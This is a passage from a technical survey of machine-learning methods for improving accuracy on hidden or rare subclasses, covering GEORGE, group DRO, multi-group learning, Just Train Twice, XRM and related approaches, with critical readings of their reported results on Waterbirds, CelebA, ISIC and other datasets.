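*w*(*x*, *c*) = *p*(*x* | *z* = *c*) / *p*(*x* | *y* = S(*c*)).

An image's weight for a subclass is the probability that the image belongs to the subclass, divided by the subclass's share of the superclass. If the subclass makes up 5% of the superclass, an image with a 50% chance of belonging to it has a weight of 10, and an image with a 1% chance has a weight of 0.2.

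Lemma 1 of their paper concerns the weighted average loss over all the images of the superclass,

R̃_c = mean of *w*(*xᵢ*, *c*) × ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*).

It states that R̃_c is an unbiased estimate of R_c, the mean loss on the true members of the subclass, and that the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training images. Computing the estimate requires knowing the true distribution of the images, but not the subclass label of any image. In a simulation with a known distribution, Sohoni and colleagues found that the difference shrank at almost exactly this rate.

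In practice, the distribution also has to come from the data. Theorem 1 covers this case. Let R̂_c be the same weighted average with estimated weights, and let *f̂* be the classifier in a family *F* that minimises the highest R̂_c. Then, with high probability,

R_robust(*f̂*) − min over *f* in *F* of R_robust(*f*) ≤ Õ(1/√*n*),

where R_robust is the highest mean loss over the true subclasses and Õ means "up to a constant and logarithmic factors". To halve the gap between *f̂* and the best possible classifier, developers need roughly four times as many images. The gap shrinks at the same rate when they know the true subclass labels.

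The theorem has demanding conditions:

- Each subclass follows its own Gaussian distribution, different from all the others, in a feature space that the developers know.
- They know how many subclasses there are, and estimate the distributions with a particular algorithm for Gaussian mixtures.
- The loss and the classifier change at a limited rate, and the classifier's parameters are bounded.
- The images used to estimate the distributions are separate from those used to train the classifier. Splitting the data in half would achieve this, but Sohoni and colleagues used all the images for both steps in their experiments.

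The first condition is the hardest to meet, because a trained network's features may not separate the subclasses, let alone form a Gaussian cluster for each one.

Methods with the same rate can also need different numbers of images. The number the algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of features, and errors in the estimated distributions matter more when a subclass is rare. In the proof, such an error can change the estimated loss by up to 3*Mε*/π, where *M* is the highest possible loss, *ε* measures the error in the distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, and π is the smallest estimated subclass share. If that share is 1%, an error of 0.001 could change the estimate by up to 30% of *M*.

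Sohoni and colleagues adapted group DRO to soft assignments, but hard clusters worked better in preliminary tests, so they used hard clusters in all the final experiments. The theorem therefore does not apply to GEORGE as they tested it, and the evidence for the method is its measured performance.

### Omitted groups

Group DRO improves only the groups on its list. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that any population with at least two groups contains a group for which one of two things is true when it is left off the list. Either ordinary training is already an optimal group DRO solution for the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than ordinary training does.

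The proof starts from the fact that ordinary training minimises a weighted average of the group losses. If group DRO with the full list gives different group losses, at least one group must have a higher loss than under ordinary training. Suppose we remove that group from the list. If group DRO can now lower the worst loss among the remaining groups, the omitted group's loss must be at least as high as the old worst loss, because otherwise the new solution would have been better for the full list too. If group DRO cannot lower the worst loss, the old solution is still optimal for the shorter list, and the omitted group still has a higher loss than under ordinary training.

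This result does not show that omitting a rare, failing subclass makes the model do worse on it, because the group omitted in this part of the proof is one that group DRO would have harmed even with a complete list of groups. That could be a common group that loses a little accuracy so that a rare one can improve.

Gourabathina and colleagues also built artificial data in which group DRO does harm an omitted group. Each example had five true features and two spurious ones. In the known groups, the first spurious feature pointed to the wrong label and the second to the right one, while in the omitted group it was the other way round. They varied the number of known groups from one to four and made the omitted group 10%, 20% or 30% as large as each known group. Accuracy on the omitted group was 6 to 40 points lower with group DRO than with ordinary training. In one of the worst cases, it fell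 from 85.1% to 44.8%.

The comparison put group DRO at a disadvantage because it gave the omitted group no weight, while ordinary training learned from that group's examples. When only one group was known, group DRO was the same as ordinary training on that group alone.

GEORGE puts every training image in some cluster, so it never excludes a subclass in this way. But a subclass hidden in a large, easy cluster can still lose nearly all its influence. If 2% of a cluster's images come from a failing subclass with a mean loss of 3, and the other 98% have a mean loss of 0.05, the cluster's mean loss is about 0.11. If another cluster's loss stays at 0.5, group DRO will keep moving weight to it, and the failing subclass may end up with less weight than in ordinary training.

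### Shifts within a group

Knowing the right groups is not enough if a group's training images differ from those the classifier is later used on. The risk is greatest for rare groups, since a few dozen images may not show how much the group varies. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* by changing which images of the rarest group were in the training and test sets. On CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, while all those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data.

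Jo and colleagues extend group DRO to prepare the network for such changes. For each training image, they look for nearby features that the network would find harder to classify, and train on those instead. The objective is

min over θ of max over *q* of the sum over *g* of *q*_g × mean over group *g* of [max over *z*′ of ℓ(*z*′, *y*)],

where *z*′ is any feature vector within a distance *ε*/√*n*_g of the image's own features. Like the size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, this gives small groups a larger safety margin. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the distance is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. But it changes what the network learns from each image, whereas the size adjustment changes only how much the group counts.

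| Dataset | Change in the rarest group at test time | Group DRO, original and shifted | Extended method, original and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | glasses | 89.3% and 59.8% | 90.4% and 72.1% |
| Waterbirds | seabirds instead of waterfowl | 90.6% and 91.7% | 90.8% and 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | images turned by 90° | 73.1% and 65.9% | 73.6% and 71.8% |

On Waterbirds, both methods seem to do better after the shift. Jo and colleagues trace this to three landbird species mislabelled as waterbirds in the original data. After they corrected the labels, group DRO reached 94.1% on the original data, so the shift lowered its score by about two points. The large effect on CelebA may therefore have more to do with glasses than with rare groups in general. The extended method still lost 18 points there. Varying the features of the training images can make a network less sensitive to small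 changes, but it cannot fully replace images of the missing kind.

### Overlapping groups

GEORGE assigns each image to exactly one cluster, but meaningful groups can overlap. A patient may belong to the groups "men", "over 70" and "high body mass index" at the same time. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, studied a framework that allows for this. In multi-group learning, the goal is a predictor *f* that satisfies

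*L*(*f* | *g*) ≤ min over *h* in *H* of *L*(*h* | *g*) + *ε*(*g*) for every group *g*,

where *L*(*f* | *g*) is the expected loss of *f* on group *g*, *H* is a family of reference classifiers and *ε*(*g*) is a tolerance that shrinks as the group gets more training examples.

Multi-group learning compares the loss on each group with the best that a reference classifier could do on that group alone, whereas group DRO compares the groups with one another. Suppose that the lowest achievable loss is 0.6 on one group and 0.1 on another. Reducing the second group's loss below 0.6 does not improve the group DRO objective, because the first group's loss is always at least 0.6. Multi-group learning requires a loss close to 0.6 on the first group and close to 0.1 on the second, so an inherently hard group does not limit how well the classifier must do on the others.

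Tosh and Hsu propose an algorithm called PREPEND. It starts with the classifier that has the lowest average loss, then searches for a group and a reference classifier that beats the current predictor on that group by more than the tolerance. If it finds such a pair, it adds the rule "if the image is in this group, use this classifier" to the front of a list. It repeats the search until no such pair remains. To classify a new image, the predictor goes down the list and applies the first rule that fits.

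The algorithm has to stop because each new rule lowers the average training loss by at least the group's share of the images times the tolerance. If the starting loss is 0.2, every group has at least 10% of the images and the tolerance is 0.05, each rule lowers the loss by at least 0.005, so there can be at most 40 rules.

Tosh and Hsu prove bounds on how far the predictor's loss on a group can exceed that of the best reference classifier. With *n*_g training examples in the group, the bound for PREPEND shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*_g^(1/3), if the share of the smallest group stays the same. Halving the bound therefore takes eight times as many examples. A more complicated algorithm, which chooses at random among classifiers, has a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*_g, so halving it takes only four times as many. This rate is nearly as good as that of knowing in advance which group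 matters and training on it alone. Both bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so developers could include many candidate groups in the hope that some come close to the unknown subclasses.

PREPEND could not use GEORGE's clusters directly, because it needs to know which groups a new image belongs to, and an image's cluster would already reveal its class. Groups for PREPEND have to be recognisable from the image alone and include images of more than one class. PREPEND's search also seems to require trying every combination of group and classifier or solving a difficult optimisation problem, and Tosh and Hsu leave open whether any of their algorithms can run efficiently.

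## What clustering plus worst-group training achieves

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on Waterbirds, U-MNIST, CelebA and ISIC in 2020 and published revised results in 2022. For each method, they averaged results over ten networks trained with different random seeds, or five on CelebA. The table shows the revised results, except for the Waterbirds oracle figures, which are from the 2020 conference version. All figures are accuracy in per cent, except those for ISIC, which are AUROC.

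| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Oracle group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst subclass | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| Waterbirds, overall | 97.3 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| U-MNIST, worst subclass | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| U-MNIST, overall | 98.7 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| CelebA, worst subclass | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
| CelebA, overall | 95.7 | 94.6 | 92.8 |
| ISIC, benign without a patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
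| ISIC, benign with a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| ISIC, overall | 0.957 | 0.927 | 0.933 |

GEORGE raised worst-case accuracy on three of the four datasets. It closed 62% of the gap between ordinary training and the oracle on U-MNIST, 47% on Waterbirds and 27% on CelebA. Overall accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points on these datasets. The oracle reduced it slightly more on U-MNIST and much more on the other two.

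The CelebA test set contains 19,962 faces, of which 180 are blond men. A model with ordinary training classifies about 73 of these men correctly, compared with about 97 for GEORGE and 161 for the oracle. GEORGE therefore gets 24 more men right than ordinary training but makes about 220 more errors over the whole test set. The oracle gets 88 more right but makes about 580 more errors overall. Whether either method is better than ordinary training depends on how much worse an error on the rare subclass is than an error on other faces.

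Sohoni and colleagues report 95% margins of error of at most 2.3 points on the worst-case accuracies, but they calculated them with a factor of 1.96, which is too small for a handful of runs. With five runs the factor should be about 2.8, so GEORGE's margin on CelebA should be 1.8 points instead of 1.3. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are far larger than that.

### The 14-point and 22-point figures

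In the abstract of the conference version, Sohoni and colleagues report an improvement in worst-case accuracy of up to 14 percentage points. The largest gain in that version's main results is 12.9 points, on Waterbirds. In the revised abstract, they report up to 22 points, although the main results changed little. The gain on Waterbirds stayed the same, and the gain on CelebA rose from 11.3 to 13.4 points.

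The 22-point gap on Waterbirds comes from a different way of choosing among checkpoints, the saved versions of the network. The validation set has a much higher share of birds on unusual backgrounds than the training set, and by default Sohoni and colleagues weighted its images to restore the training proportions. When they removed the weights and still chose the checkpoint by worst-cluster accuracy, GEORGE reached 83.3%. Ordinary training reached 60.7%, with the checkpoint chosen by average accuracy on the same unweighted images.

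The difference between GEORGE and ordinary training is 22.6 points, compared with 12.9 in the main results. Of the extra 9.7 points, 7.1 come from GEORGE's higher accuracy and 2.6 from ordinary training's lower accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues argue that training and validation sets often differ in practice, but developers who don't know that a rare subclass exists cannot deliberately collect more validation images of it. If their validation images come from the same source as their training images, the 12.9-point difference is the better guide.

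The revised paper separately reports that GEORGE cuts worst-case error by an average of 22%. Worst-case error fell by 35% on Waterbirds (from 36.7% to 23.8%), 30% on U-MNIST and 22% on CelebA. On ISIC, it fell by 1% for biopsied lesions, if error is measured as 1 minus the AUROC. The mean of these four reductions is 22%. The same calculation for the oracle gives 51%, also matching the paper.

### Training objective and choice of checkpoint

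GEORGE uses its clusters to define the training groups and to choose the checkpoint. To separate the two effects, Sohoni and colleagues also chose checkpoints by true worst-case accuracy on the validation set, for ordinary training and for GEORGE. The table gives worst-case accuracy on the test set.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, usual checkpoint | Ordinary training, checkpoint chosen with true subclasses | GEORGE, checkpoint chosen with clusters | GEORGE, checkpoint chosen with true subclasses |
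|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 68.8 | 76.2 | 83.8 |
| U-MNIST | 93.9 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 54.9 |

When both methods use the true subclasses to choose checkpoints, GEORGE still leads by 15.0 points on Waterbirds, 1.8 on U-MNIST and 8.6 on CelebA. The training objective therefore accounts for much of the improvement. On CelebA, the lead shrinks from 13.4 to 8.6 points, so a better choice of checkpoint may explain about a third of the original gain. Training on average loss and choosing the checkpoint by worst-cluster accuracy would test this more directly, but the comparison doesn't include that combination.

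On Waterbirds, choosing the checkpoint by worst-cluster accuracy on the unweighted validation set worked almost as well (83.3%) as choosing it with the true subclasses (83.8%). When the validation set was weighted, worst-cluster accuracy was a poorer guide, and the result was more than seven points lower.

The networks also differed in their settings, so the comparison with ordinary training changes more than the objective. On Waterbirds, GEORGE's second network had a penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as in ordinary training, and a learning rate 100 times lower. This probably didn't give GEORGE an unfair advantage, because Sagawa and colleagues had found that a strong penalty made ordinary training much worse on the rare groups.

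### Random groups and superclasses as groups

Sohoni and colleagues ran two control experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, keeping GEORGE's penalty and learning rate but replacing its clusters. The first used group DRO with the superclasses as groups. The second divided each superclass at random into groups of the same sizes as the true subclasses. If GEORGE's clusters contain useful information about the subclasses, GEORGE should do better than both controls.

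In the conference version, Sohoni and colleagues say that training with random groups generally performed about as well as ordinary training. They expected this, because random groups within a superclass have similar average losses, which leaves group DRO little to correct. They also say that GEORGE outperformed group DRO on the superclasses. But in an appendix to the revised version, they acknowledge that GEORGE did worse than the controls on CelebA when it used the classifier's own features.

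Class imbalance is a likely reason that simpler groups did at least as well as clusters on CelebA. Only 15% of the CelebA training faces are blond, and group DRO can give more weight to the blond class even if its groups are unrelated to gender. If the blond class receives half of the weight, blond men's share rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Random groups can have the same effect, since each one lies within a single superclass. The 13-point gain on CelebA is therefore poor evidence that the clusters helped.

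### Why ISIC did not improve

GEORGE's clusters matched the known subclasses best on ISIC, where they separated benign lesions with and without a coloured patch almost perfectly. Yet the AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.912 for lesions without a patch and barely changed for biopsied lesions. Training with the true patch labels did not help either, so accurate clusters do not guarantee that group DRO will improve the worst subclass.

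One reason is that these subclasses are not rare. Patch-free lesions are about half of the benign images and biopsied ones nearly a quarter, so ordinary training already gives them plenty of weight. Another reason, Sohoni and colleagues suspect, is that these subclasses are inherently harder to classify. They found that even group DRO with the patch labels did not significantly reduce the training loss on patch-free lesions, although it was designed to do so. A network with too little capacity could explain that, but poor generalisation to test images could not. For biopsied lesions, which are hard to diagnose by eye, the photographs may contain too little information.

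The oracle on ISIC had labels only for the patches, so its AUROC of 0.875 on biopsied lesions doesn't show what group DRO would achieve with biopsy labels. GEORGE came closer to testing that, because in 70% of runs one of its clusters consisted mostly of biopsied lesions, but this made no difference to the result.

Training against the worst group also made the networks worse on the easy images without improving them on the hard ones. The overall AUROC is an average over the benign images, so the figures imply that the AUROC for lesions with a patch fell from about 0.99 to 0.94 with both GEORGE and the oracle.

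In the more favourable conference version, Sohoni and colleagues reported that GEORGE raised the AUROC for biopsied lesions, which they called the clinically meaningful subclass, from 0.872 to 0.881. The margins of error were 0.010 and 0.005, so the rise could have been due to chance, and it almost disappeared in the revised results.

Later methods have not done much better. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports new ISIC experiments with six methods, including its own. Its own method had the highest AUROCs, 0.924 for patch-free lesions and 0.880 for biopsied ones, but ordinary training reached 0.922 and 0.875, and the differences are within the margins of error. Four of the six methods used subclass labels for the validation set, so failure to find the subclasses does not fully explain the lack of progress.

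### Pretrained features on CelebA

When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the pretrained BiT features instead of the classifier's own, worst-case accuracy on CelebA rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, two points below the oracle. This is much stronger evidence for clustering than the original result, because only the groups used in training had changed. Average accuracy over the four subclasses was 90.6%, compared with 80.5% for ordinary training. Overall accuracy fell to 91.5%, lower than with the oracle.

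The obvious explanation is that the BiT clusters matched the blond men better. The conference version complicates this explanation, as the next table shows.

| Version and features | Precision for blond men | Recall | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, classifier's own | 0.13 | 0.90 | 52.4% |
| 2020, BiT | 0.15 | 0.98 | 86.0% |
| 2022, classifier's own | 0.14 | 0.88 | 53.7% |
| 2022, BiT | 0.93 | 0.68 | 87.3% |

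In 2020, clusters with nearly the same precision and recall led to results 34 points apart. In 2022, the much purer BiT cluster added only about one point. The precision and recall of a single cluster therefore predict final accuracy poorly.

They don't show, for example, which women share the cluster with the blond men. With the classifier's features, these are women whose hair colour was hard for the network to classify, for whatever reason. With BiT features, they may look more like the men. The clusters of non-blond faces may also matter, since BiT features separated the men and women among them far better than the classifier's features did. A network that uses gender as a clue to hair colour will do worse on non-blond women, and if those women form their own group, group DRO will discourage this.

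BiT features gave 87.3% accuracy on CelebA but worse results than the classifier's own features on the other three datasets. The silhouette score was higher for the classifier's own features on all four, so developers who relied on it would have got 53.7% on CelebA. The 87.3% shows what clustering can achieve with the right features, but GEORGE has no reliable way to select them.

### Measuring the improvement without subclass labels

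Developers would also have to judge from the clusters whether retraining had worked. Sohoni and colleagues report worst-cluster accuracy before and after.

| Dataset | Worst cluster, ordinary training and GEORGE | True worst subclass, ordinary training and GEORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8 and 78.3 | 63.3 and 76.2 |
| U-MNIST | 92.3 and 93.5 | 93.9 and 95.7 |
| CelebA | 56.7 and 70.8 | 40.3 and 53.7 |

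On CelebA, accuracy on the worst cluster rose by about as much as accuracy on blond men, but it was still 17 points too high as an estimate of that accuracy. On Waterbirds, developers would have seen a gain of 1.5 points when the true gain was 12.9, and might have decided that a second network wasn't worth training. In the conference version, GEORGE's worst-cluster accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.5%, which would have made the network look far better than it was. Sohoni and colleagues add that without the validation and test weights, the estimates were within two points of the true values for both methods.

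### Later clustering methods

Seo and colleagues got much better results on CelebA without BiT features. They gave more weight to small clusters and to clusters with a high loss, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.5% for hair colour, averaged over three runs. Group DRO with the true groups reached 87.9%. On Waterbirds, their method raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.4%, compared with 80.8% for group DRO.

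Weighting the clusters only by loss, which the paper describes as close to GEORGE, gave 57.4% accuracy on CelebA, similar to GEORGE's 53.7%. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from giving small clusters more weight. That weighting also makes the blond class count about as much as the much larger non-blond class, so class balance may explain part of the gain here too.

Seo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 CelebA attributes whose prediction depends on gender, such as pale skin and double chins. Worst-group accuracy averaged 39.9% with ordinary training, 69.8% with clusters and 69.7% with group DRO, which uses the true group labels. Matching group DRO is less impressive if it was a weak baseline, however. For heavy makeup, it reached only 21.4%, compared with 17.4% for ordinary training and 39.8% for clusters. They trained for 100 epochs with a regularisation penalty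 of 0.01, and group DRO may have needed a stronger penalty to avoid memorising the rare groups.

Clusters did better than known group labels when those labels left out relevant attributes. Seo and colleagues gave group DRO only gender labels, then measured average accuracy over groups defined by gender and one of 25 other attributes. Training with clusters, which used no group labels, gave higher accuracy on seven of eight prediction tasks, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. On six attributes that showed little dependence on gender, the clusters did no harm, and worst-group accuracy rose from 81.0% to 84.1%.

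*Debiasify* (2024) combines feature clusters with self-distillation, in which a network learns partly from its own outputs or features. Using 16 clusters instead of the default eight generally raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds, but it lowered the average accuracy over groups and took longer. With only two clusters, worst-group accuracy dropped markedly on CelebA but less on Waterbirds and on a collection of skin photographs.

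Chakraborty and colleagues' ExMap has the highest accuracy on Waterbirds among these clustering methods. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. ExMap clusters heatmaps of the validation images, then retrains only the network's last layer on validation images balanced across the inferred groups. Retraining on validation images gives it a considerable advantage over GEORGE on Waterbirds, because birds on unusual backgrounds are far more common in the validation set than in the training set.

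That advantage is absent on CelebA, where the subclass proportions are about the same in both sets. ExMap still did about 30 points better there than GEORGE with its default features. The heatmaps contributed little, since clustering ordinary features and retraining in the same way gave results only about one point lower. How a method uses the clusters therefore seems to matter more on these two datasets than whether it clusters features or heatmaps.

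### Copied results and new tests of GEORGE

Papers often compare a new method with GEORGE by copying its published accuracies. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, from June 2026, takes its GEORGE results for Waterbirds, CelebA, ISIC and U-MNIST from Sohoni and colleagues. It lists training times for GEORGE on its own hardware, but no new accuracies. It also copies ExMap's results for Waterbirds and CelebA, but runs new ExMap tests on ISIC and U-MNIST. Copying results doesn't confirm them, and differences in image processing or tuning can affect the ranking.

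Results for GEORGE on a fifth dataset come from a 2022 paper by Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, which introduced a rival method called Correct-n-Contrast. This test of GEORGE was not independent, because Sohoni and Ré worked on both methods. The dataset has five classes of handwritten digits, and 99.5% of the training digits have the colour typical of their class. Each unusual combination of class and colour has only about 13 training images. In the test set, colour and class are unrelated.

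Ordinary training gave 0% accuracy on the worst group and 20.1% on average, about what a network would get by using only the colour. GEORGE reached 76.4% on the worst group, close to the 78.5% that group DRO reached using the true groups. The dataset suits clustering well because a network that classifies by colour gets nearly all the unusual digits wrong, which should make them easy to separate from the rest.

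On U-MNIST, ExMap reached 96.7% in the new test, one point above GEORGE's published result and level with the oracle. Ordinary training already gets 93.9% of the 8s right, which leaves all the methods little room to improve.

### Medical images beyond ISIC

*Beyond Metadata* tested a method similar to GEORGE's second stage on three medical collections, running group DRO on groups discovered without labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and lesion location. It includes Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives extra weight to images that a first network misclassified, and last-layer retraining (DFR).

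| Method | Eye photographs | Skin lesions | Chest x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO on discovered groups | 51.5% | 20.5% | 48.1% |
| JTT | 60.3% | 27.6% | 61.5% |
| DFR | 65.7% | 26.8% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO on CAPRA's groups | 69.9% | 33.2% | 61.4% |

Group DRO on discovered groups did worst in all three collections. Replacing those groups with CAPRA's predicted attributes raised group DRO's accuracy by 13 to 18 points, so the poor quality of the discovered groups was a large part of the problem. Unlike GEORGE, however, CAPRA needs a small set of images with known attributes. Even with CAPRA's groups, group DRO was 16 points behind DFR on chest x-rays.

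The comparison leaves out ordinary training, so these results don't show whether using discovered groups is better or worse than using none. The comparison is also not a rerun of GEORGE, which has its own procedure for finding clusters and choosing checkpoints. *Beyond Metadata* notes that group DRO is a less natural fit for data without recorded groups.

Masroor and colleagues found a more favourable but smaller effect. They took six training methods, most designed to reduce performance gaps between patient groups, and replaced the demographic groups with clusters of image features. They measured the lowest AUROC in any demographic group and averaged it over seven ways of dividing the patients in two skin-image collections and one mammography collection.

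The best method, FairDi, trains a separate expert network for each group and combines what they learn in a single network. Its lowest AUROC averaged 0.851 with demographic groups and 0.869 with clusters, compared with 0.821 for ordinary training. Clusters also helped four of the other five methods, by 0.004 to 0.012, and made almost no difference to the fifth. Adding demographic information to the features before clustering gave worse results on nearly every measure.

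Five of the seven divisions come from one skin-lesion collection, HAM10000, so the average depends heavily on it. The evaluation also uses demographic groups, which matched the clusters only weakly. Under ordinary training, the AUROC on HAM10000 ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the clusters that contained both benign and malignant lesions. Results for the worst age group or sex could improve without any improvement in the cluster at 0.61, which is closer to a hidden subclass than those groups are.

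## Finding neglected images without clustering

A network's mistakes can also stand in for subclass labels. If a network learns a spurious feature first, stopping its training early will leave it classifying most of the common images correctly and many of the rare ones incorrectly. GEORGE uses this signal on Waterbirds and CelebA, where its clusters are ranges of the classifier's score. Other methods use the errors directly, without clustering.

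### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed one of the simplest versions, JTT:

1. Train a network on average loss for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training images it misclassifies, the "error set".
3. Make a new training set that repeats each image in the error set λ times and includes every other image once.
4. Train a second network on the new set with average loss, and discard the first.

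The first network has to stop early because a fully trained one may fit every image and leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse with much shorter or longer training.

The error set on Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). The next table shows the error set's approximate make-up, calculated from how over-represented each group was.

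| Group | Share of the training set | Share of the error set | Test accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% | 72.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% | 99.3% |

JTT's simpler procedure found waterbirds on land about as well as GEORGE, whose best cluster for this subclass had almost the same precision (0.19) and recall (0.91). Repeating each image that JTT's first model misclassified 50 times (λ = 50), for example, would raise this subclass from 1.2% of the training images to about 14%.

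More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, whose background should have helped the network. Liu and colleagues suspect that it misclassified them because waterbirds are the smaller class. Still, removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular images.

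Keeping the error set fixed also helped. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when the researchers updated the set every 10 epochs during the second round of training, and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. A related method, CVaR DRO, minimises the mean loss over the images that currently have the highest losses. Its worst-group accuracy was only 75.9%, and the share of waterbirds on land among its high-loss images varied between 1% and 10% during training.

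### How many of the errors are rare images

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for the share of rare images in an error set. Suppose that a spurious feature agrees with the label in a share ρ of the images, and that the network predicts the class this feature suggests except for a share ε of slips. It then misclassifies a share ε of the common images and 1 − ε of the rare ones, so the rare share of the errors is

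(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

The paper's example has a correlation of 95% and a slip rate of 2%. Of 1,000 images, the network misclassifies 49 of the 50 rare ones and 19 of the 950 common ones, so rare images make up 72% of the errors. This share is sensitive to both the correlation and the slip rate.

| Correlation ρ | Slip rate ε | Rare images among the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 72% |
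| 95% | 10% | 32% |
| 99% | 2% | 33% |
| 99% | 10% | 8% |

The two rare groups made up only about 46% of JTT's error set on Waterbirds, which also has a correlation of 95%. The formula assumes the same error rate for both classes, but the first network misclassified waterbirds on water far more often than landbirds on land.

The paper uses a network's errors to build neural classification trees (NCT). After a first round of training, NCT splits each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified images and a "hard" branch of misclassified ones. It then trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class, and can repeat the split. For a new image, the highest-scoring branch gives the class and shows whether the image resembles those the network misclassified. After one split, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men.

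NCT doesn't need subclass labels to decide when to stop splitting. It groups the validation images by predicted branch and uses the lowest group accuracy to estimate worst-case accuracy, much as GEORGE does with clusters.

### Environments, contrasts and twins

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first network to divide the training set into two "environments". Their method, EIIL, starts from the idea that a good feature should have the same relationship to the label everywhere. If Φ(*x*) stands for the network's features, then for every value *h*,

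E[*y* | Φ(*x*) = *h*, environment 1] = E[*y* | Φ(*x*) = *h*, environment 2].

EIIL looks for the division that breaks this rule the most for the first network. It gives each image a probability of belonging to each environment, then adjusts these probabilities to make each environment's loss as sensitive as possible to rescaling the network's scores.

If the first network uses only the background, the worst division puts the images whose background matches the bird in one environment and the rest in another. The network is always right in the first environment, where it would benefit from more confidence, and always wrong in the second, where it would benefit from less. A second network is then trained with group DRO or another method that uses the environments. If the first network relies on both the bird and the background, Creager and colleagues can no longer guarantee the best division.

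*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the first network's predictions to choose which images to compare when training the second. For example, the first network might have classified a waterbird as a landbird, probably because it was on land. The second network learns to give this image features similar to those of correctly classified waterbirds, which are mostly on water, and different from those of correctly classified landbirds, which are mostly on land. At the same time, a standard classification loss trains the second network to predict the class.

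Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gap between the worst-group loss and the average loss within a class is at most

*BC*₁ × (largest average feature distance between two groups of the class) + *C*₂√(8 log(*m*/δ)/*n*),

where *B* limits the last layer's weights, *C*₁ limits how fast the loss can change, *C*₂ is the highest possible loss, *m* is the number of groups in the class, δ is the chance that the bound fails and *n* is the size of the smallest group. For 56 waterbirds on land, two groups and δ = 5%, the second term alone is 0.73*C*₂, so the theorem guarantees very little for a group that small. The researchers also found that clustering the first network's features identified the groups better than its raw predictions did, so contrastive training and clustering can work together.

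All these methods depend on a first network that has learned the spurious feature without memorising the exceptions. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid having to stop training at the right moment. They train twin networks, each on a random half of the training set, and look at each twin's predictions for the other half, which it cannot have memorised.

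XRM also makes the twins more biased on purpose. When a twin misclassifies an unseen image, XRM may replace the image's label with the wrong prediction, and the other twin then trains on it. The probability of a replacement is

(*p* − 1/*C*) × *C*/(*C* − 1),

where *p* is the twin's confidence in its prediction and *C* is the number of classes. With two classes, a confidence of 90% gives an 80% chance of replacement, and a confidence of 50% gives none. If one twin is sure that a waterbird on land is a landbird, the other probably learns to call it a landbird too, and both come to rely more on the background.

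After training, XRM puts every image that either twin misclassifies into one environment and the rest into another. Each combination of environment and class label then becomes a group for group DRO. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' settings that result in the most replaced labels, which requires no subclass labels.

XRM with group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. In the same experiments, group DRO with the true groups reached 86.5% and 88.3%. The Waterbirds comparison makes XRM look somewhat better than it should, because Sohoni and colleagues reported 90.7% for group DRO with the true groups.

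### When errors are a poor guide

Mislabelled images are as much of a problem for error sets as for clusters, because a network that classifies them correctly is counted as wrong. If 1% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, 48 images would be mislabelled, about as many as the waterbirds on land in JTT's error set. XRM's use of held-out images does not solve this. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that an earlier method used confident mistakes on held-out images to detect label noise.

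A subclass can also be hard without being misclassified. On ISIC, ordinary training classifies every benign image correctly at the default threshold, so an error set would contain only malignant images and none of the difficult biopsied lesions. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports an AUROC for biopsied lesions of 0.827 with JTT, compared with 0.875 with ordinary training.

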